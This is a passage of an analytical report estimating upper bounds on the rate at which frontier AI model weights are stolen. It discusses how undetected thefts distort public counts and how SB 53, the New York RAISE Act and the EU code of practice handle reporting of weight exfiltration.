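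If the chance were 1 per cent a year, a clean record would occur 79 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent a year it would occur 29 per cent of the time, and at 10 per cent, 8 per cent of the time. Of these three, the clean record fits 1 per cent best, but it would hardly be surprising at 5 per cent.

Statisticians often report a 95 per cent upper bound, which here is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only one time in 20. When p is small, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of developer-years, which gives 3/24, or 12.5 per cent a year (the exact answer is 11.7 per cent). The clean record is therefore strong evidence against rates above about 12.5 per cent, but weak evidence against anything lower. The bound should not be read as an estimate that developers lose their weights one year in eight.

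The bound also holds only if every theft becomes known. If only a fraction d of thefts become known, the bound is 3/(24 × d). The table gives the results, along with those for one known theft, which use about 4.74 instead of 3.

| Share of thefts that become known | Upper bound with no known theft | Upper bound with one known theft |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.5% a year | about 20% |
| Half | 25% | about 40% |
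| A quarter | 50% | about 79% |

If only one theft in eight becomes known, the upper bound on the theft rate is 100 per cent even with no known thefts, so a clean record cannot rule out any rate.

Even the lowest figure in the table allows a lot of risk. If each of the six developers had a 12.5 per cent chance of losing its weights next year, the chance that at least one would lose them would be 55 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take 300 developer-years without a theft, which is 50 years for six developers, even if every theft becomes known.

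The calculation assumes that the six developers' risks are independent, and they probably aren't. The developers use some of the same vendors, hire from the same pool of people and run much of the same software. At the extreme, if all six would have lost their weights in the same years, the record contains only four independent observations, one for each year, and the bound rises to 53 per cent.

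The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. The weights of a leading model are worth far more now than four years ago, attackers have better tools, and developers have added defences. If only the most recent year resembles the next one, there are just six developer-years of data and the bound is 39 per cent.

Fireworks does not belong in this calculation as the one known theft, because the 24 developer-years cover frontier developers, while the weights at Fireworks seem to have belonged to companies that customise open models. Counting thefts from those companies would require adding the developer-years of all such companies. There are probably many thousands of them, though nobody has a good figure for how many companies keep private weights somewhere. Their rate of theft could be very low even though the number of incidents is higher.

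The count of zero thefts covers every route, so the bound also applies to theft through vendors. The count can't show whether vendors account for a small part of the remaining risk or most of it.

### Which thefts become public

The most important unknown in the calculation is the share of thefts that become known, which must vary greatly with the kind of thief. Practically everyone in the field would know if someone had published a frontier model's weights, so the 12.5 per cent bound needs almost no correction for thefts that end in publication. But if a state agency stole weights and kept its copy on a closed network, the theft could easily stay unknown, so the lack of known thefts is almost no evidence that this hasn't happened.

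Public counts capture only some extortion. An extortionist has to tell the victim and often tells the public to add pressure, but Verizon notes that criminals sometimes don't publicise victims who pay very quickly. A developer that paid at once for the return of its weights might therefore never appear in any count. Criminals also reuse old breaches and invent new ones to look more successful, so some recorded cases are false. Offers of stolen code like TeamPCP's need checking before anybody counts them.

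Verizon acknowledges that its data are more likely to include publicly disclosed breaches and less likely to include classified ones. This could seriously distort the split by motive. If, hypothetically, 90 per cent of financially motivated breaches came to light but only 10 per cent of espionage breaches did, there would be about 98 actual financial breaches for every 88 known ones, and 130 actual espionage breaches for every 13 known ones. Espionage would then account for more breaches than financial crime, although the published figures show almost seven financial breaches for each espionage breach. The true detection rates are unknown, but even a smaller gap between them could make the published split misleading.

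Breach counts depend on the type of data stolen as well as the type of thief. US state laws make companies notify people whose personal data they lose, and often the state's attorney general too, so outsiders can learn a lot about the drivers affected by the Fireworks break-ins. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* lists 2,567 affected people in Massachusetts, 3,430 in South Carolina and 1,873 in Rhode Island. For the model weights, the public accounts don't give the number of models affected, what the models could do or who owned them.

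When no such law applies, a company can keep a break-in quiet, as OpenAI did with its 2023 break-in. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, which relays a New York Times report, says that the company told its staff and board about the intrusion into its internal forum, but not the public or the FBI. Its reason was that the forum contained no customer data. The public learned of the break-in from the press more than a year later. Until then, any outsider's list of break-ins at AI developers was missing one at the best-known company in the field. A theft of weights wouldn't involve customer data either, so it could go unreported for the same reason.

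### What developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. But these laws mostly don't fill the gap that privacy laws leave when someone quietly steals model weights.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration (removal), counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copies the weights and nobody gets hurt, the theft doesn't meet that test. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts as an incident, but only once the harm has happened.

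*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the text of SB 53 and the New York Act as substantially identical, so New York's test for stolen weights is probably the same as SB 53's. The New York Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

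The laws also concern frontier developers and their own models, so a company that loses a customised open model through its inference provider probably does not have to report the loss under either Act, however much the model was worth. It would have to rely on its contract with the provider to find out about the loss. A publicly traded company might have to tell investors, as Coinbase did, if the theft were serious enough to affect their decisions.

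The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. According to Delaney and colleagues, companies that have signed it must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, even if no one was injured. Signing is voluntary, though, and the reports go to the EU's AI Office.

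Reports to a regulator don't necessarily improve the public count. California, for example, exempts incident reports from its public records law. Some secrecy is justified. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their defences against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing the details could help a malicious employee. A report on how somebody stole a model's weights would contain the same kind of detail. A regulator could therefore know about a theft for years while everyone else still based their estimates on a count of zero thefts.
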